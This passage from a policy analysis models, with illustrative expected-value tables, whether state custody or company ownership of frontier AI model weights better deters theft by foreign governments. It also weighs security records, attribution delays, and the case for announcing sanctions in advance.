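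The famous intrusions compared earlier give a rough check on that ratio. Four of the five that hit only companies or other private bodies brought some penalty, compared with one of the four that hit only or mainly agencies. A penalty was therefore about three times as likely when the victims were private, but nine cases are far too few to confirm the invented figures.

Now suppose custody also improves security and cuts the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2. This lowers the expected gain by 0.3 × $5 billion, or $1.5 billion. The next table uses a penalty of $1 billion throughout.

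| Arrangement | s | p | Expected gain to the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-held, weaker security | 0.5 | 0.21 | $2.29 billion |
| State-held, weaker security | 0.5 | 0.08 | $2.42 billion |
| State-held, stronger security | 0.2 | 0.08 | $0.92 billion |
| Company-held, stronger security | 0.2 | 0.21 | $0.79 billion |

Moving the weights into state custody without improving their security makes the theft slightly more attractive. Better security matters far more than the lower chance of a penalty, which reduces deterrence by only $0.13 billion. The thief does worst when a company holds the weights and protects them as well as the government would. But the thief's expected gain is positive in every row, so none of these arrangements would deter a state that cared only about that gain.

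### When the result reverses

State custody could deter theft better than company ownership if the government became much more willing to respond. The next table changes the inputs for state-held weights and keeps the figure for company-held weights at 0.21.

| Change for state-held weights | Chance of a penalty | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the company case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 2.6 |
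| The government detects every theft | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| It makes an accusation after every detection | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| It imposes a penalty after every accusation | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Chance of accusation rises to 0.7 and of a penalty to 0.9 | 0.315 | 0.67 |

The government would have to make at least two of the three steps more likely, or impose a heavier penalty, because making any one step certain would not be enough. If CSIS is right that an intrusion near nuclear systems would provoke a much stronger response, the penalty might well be three times as large. Custody would then deter slightly better even if each step remained as likely as before.

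With the original probabilities, the better security outweighs the lost deterrence as long as the penalty is below about $11.5 billion. Few if any penalties for hacking have come close to costing a foreign government that much. American tariffs affected far more trade, but they were mostly a response to other complaints, and American importers paid most of the duties.

The comparison also depends on how much the weights are worth to the thief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading closed model, whose weights are kept private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. If the weights were worth only $500 million to the thief, the better security would remove $150 million of expected gain, only $20 million more than the $130 million of deterrence lost. The $5 billion figure assumes that the thief also values getting the model early and using it for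 military purposes.

### Whether custody would improve security

The answer therefore depends on whether the government would guard the weights better than the company does. Its record on ordinary networks is poor. OPM ignored years of security warnings, and the State, Commerce and Treasury departments all lost unclassified material to Chinese hackers. A classified machine with no internet connection is much harder to reach, although CSIS notes that such machines are not immune.

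Companies' security may already be weak. An article in War on the Rocks compares it to Swiss cheese. In an April 2025 report cited there, the consultancy Gladstone AI said that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to critical intellectual property, including model weights. No public evidence confirms this, but if it is even roughly right, a company's s could be well above 0.5.

A government project might need protections such as sealed buildings, armed guards, computers with no outside connection and strict background checks, according to AI Frontiers. Staffing would be difficult because, by some estimates, nearly half of the best AI researchers come from China, and many might not pass the checks. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's security scale, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would apply only to the small groups that work directly with the weights.

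Much of the extra protection from state custody would come from keeping the model offline, which a company cannot do with a model it sells online. Nevo said there was no reliable way to ensure that nobody could extract the weights of an AI system connected to the internet. Venado can stay offline because all its users work at three laboratories. The government could also keep an unreleased model offline, but not one that hundreds of millions of people use every day.

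A company could also get government help without handing over its weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues suggest in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that the highest levels of protection might need such help, for example with vetting staff to government standards. They also note that weights can be kept on a few secure servers, while the knowledge of how to train a model is spread across code, documents and people's heads. Whether the company or the government held the weights, a thief who could not get them might still steal enough of that knowledge to build a similar model.

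### Why weights fit the old cases badly

The old American distinction between espionage and commercial theft works best when stolen information has one obvious use. SolarWorld's production costs were useful to a competitor and OPM's files were useful to a spy service, but model weights are useful to both. Lohn told the commission that leading models are starting to provide an advantage in hacking, and that China could also use stolen AI technology to build up its industry and undercut American companies.

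The same theft could also serve a classic intelligence purpose, finding out what a rival can do. Lohn said that China would have to steal Anthropic's Mythos model to learn its abilities, because Anthropic had not made it available to try. But once Chinese hackers had the weights, nothing would stop them from giving a copy to a Chinese company.

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that models still in testing would be particularly valuable, and that China would probably use stolen ones for military purposes. China could then plausibly claim that it had taken the weights for its armed forces, which the 2015 agreement did not forbid. The claim would be even easier to believe if the weights had come from an American weapons laboratory.

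Weights also benefit a thief much sooner than most stolen secrets do. A manufacturer that obtains a turbine design still needs a factory and experienced engineers, whereas a state that copies weights could probably start using the model within days or weeks if it has enough suitable chips and some software.

American penalties usually come long after the hack. The government took about four months to formally blame the SVR for SolarWinds, and longer to blame China for the Exchange hacks. Lohn estimated in April 2026 that Chinese models tended to be about six months behind the best American ones. A thief could therefore benefit from stolen weights for most of those six months before the United States accused anyone.

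Nobody can take back stolen weights. After the Microsoft email theft, federal agencies could replace the exposed passwords, and after the OPM breach, the CIA could withdraw officers from Beijing. No such step makes a stolen model stop working, and the International AI Safety Report warns that thieves could run one without its safeguards. Sanctions often work as a bargaining tool because the United States can offer to lift them if the other state stops what it is doing. A state that has already copied the weights has nothing left to stop, so a penalty can only discourage future thefts.

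The Fujian Jinhua case suggests a partial remedy. Losing American equipment stalled Jinhua's plans, whether or not it had the stolen designs. Restricting a thief's access to advanced chips could similarly limit how many copies of a stolen model the thief could run. In the worked example, this would reduce V without requiring anyone to prove who committed the theft.

Weights lose value as better models appear. OPM's files will stay useful as long as the people in them work for the government, but few states would take a great risk in late 2026 to steal o3. Delaying a thief by a year can therefore be almost as good as stopping the theft.

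### Announcing the penalty in advance

Since weights do not fit the old distinction, the United States could state in advance that it will punish anyone who steals them, regardless of who holds them or the thief's motive. Gekker and colleagues recommend a detailed, mostly secret policy for officials and a short, less specific public statement to influence foreign governments. They want stealing weights or attacking AI infrastructure to bring consequences, such as sanctions, in proportion to the harm. Without such a policy, they argue, the United States might respond only after a theft, and risk escalation without having had a chance to prevent it.

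Existing policies do not go that far. A national security memorandum of October 2024 told the intelligence agencies to prioritise protecting American AI from foreign spies, but it contained no threat against the spies or anyone else abroad. The White House's NSTM-4 memorandum concerns distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. The pending bill on model theft also concerns distillation. It would require the government to assess such copying and would allow sanctions over it, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Lohn doubted that the bill had enough "teeth".

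The Center for Data Innovation (2026) thinks existing computer-crime and trade-secret laws are probably inadequate against large-scale copying of models by state-linked groups. This is a problem in cases of distillation, where the copier may be a paying customer. But hackers who break into a network and copy weights clearly commit a crime, and the Treasury can already sanction them for unauthorised access if it finds a significant threat. The US government could therefore make its declaration without waiting for Congress.

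In the worked example, a declaration would mainly raise the chance of a penalty after an accusation. If this chance rose to 0.9 for both holders, the overall chance of a penalty would be 0.315 for company-held weights and 0.18 for state-held ones. With a $1 billion penalty, this would hardly matter, because the thief would still expect to gain more than $2 billion at the weaker level of security. A $10 billion penalty would give very different results, because the expected penalty would be $3.15 billion for company-held weights and $1.8 billion for state-held ones.

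| Weights, with a $10 billion penalty | Expected gain without a declaration | Expected gain with a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Company-held, s = 0.5 | $0.4 billion | −$0.65 billion |
| State-held, s = 0.5 | $1.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| State-held, s = 0.2 | $0.2 billion | −$0.8 billion |

A declaration could thus deter theft, but only if the penalty were very large and foreign governments believed the threat. They have reasons to doubt it, since the United States made earlier threats but imposed no sanctions over the SVR's later campaigns or over distillation. A president who would not risk the trade truce with China over Salt Typhoon might not risk it over stolen weights either.

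Congress could make the threat more credible by making a penalty mandatory. Such a requirement helps explain why the sanctions over Ding's theft went ahead despite the truce, but those sanctions did not target a Chinese ministry. A law requiring severe sanctions on a ministry could force the president into a confrontation even when the evidence was disputed. Gekker and colleagues warn against commitments that leave so little flexibility. As a compromise, Congress could require a modest minimum, such as sanctions on the hackers and on any company that knowingly used the weights, and leave anything heavier to the president.

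A declaration has other risks. Gekker and colleagues note that it could draw attention to how valuable and poorly protected the weights are. It could also give officials a reason to keep quiet about a theft, since confirming one would force them to act or admit that the threat was empty. This risk would be greater for state-held weights, because the government could more easily hide their theft.

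The hardest question is whether the United States would itself follow a rule against stealing weights. At present it would give up little by promising not to steal Chinese companies' weights, because anyone can download many of the best Chinese models. But a rule that protected all weights would also cover the Chinese military's, which American agencies would very probably try to steal. Chris Painter argued about SolarWinds that a state can punish others for spying on it without claiming that spying is always wrong. By that reasoning, the United States could declare that it will respond to any theft of American weights and promise nothing about its own conduct. That would be more honest than agreeing to a rule it intended to break, but it would give allies less reason to join in the penalties.
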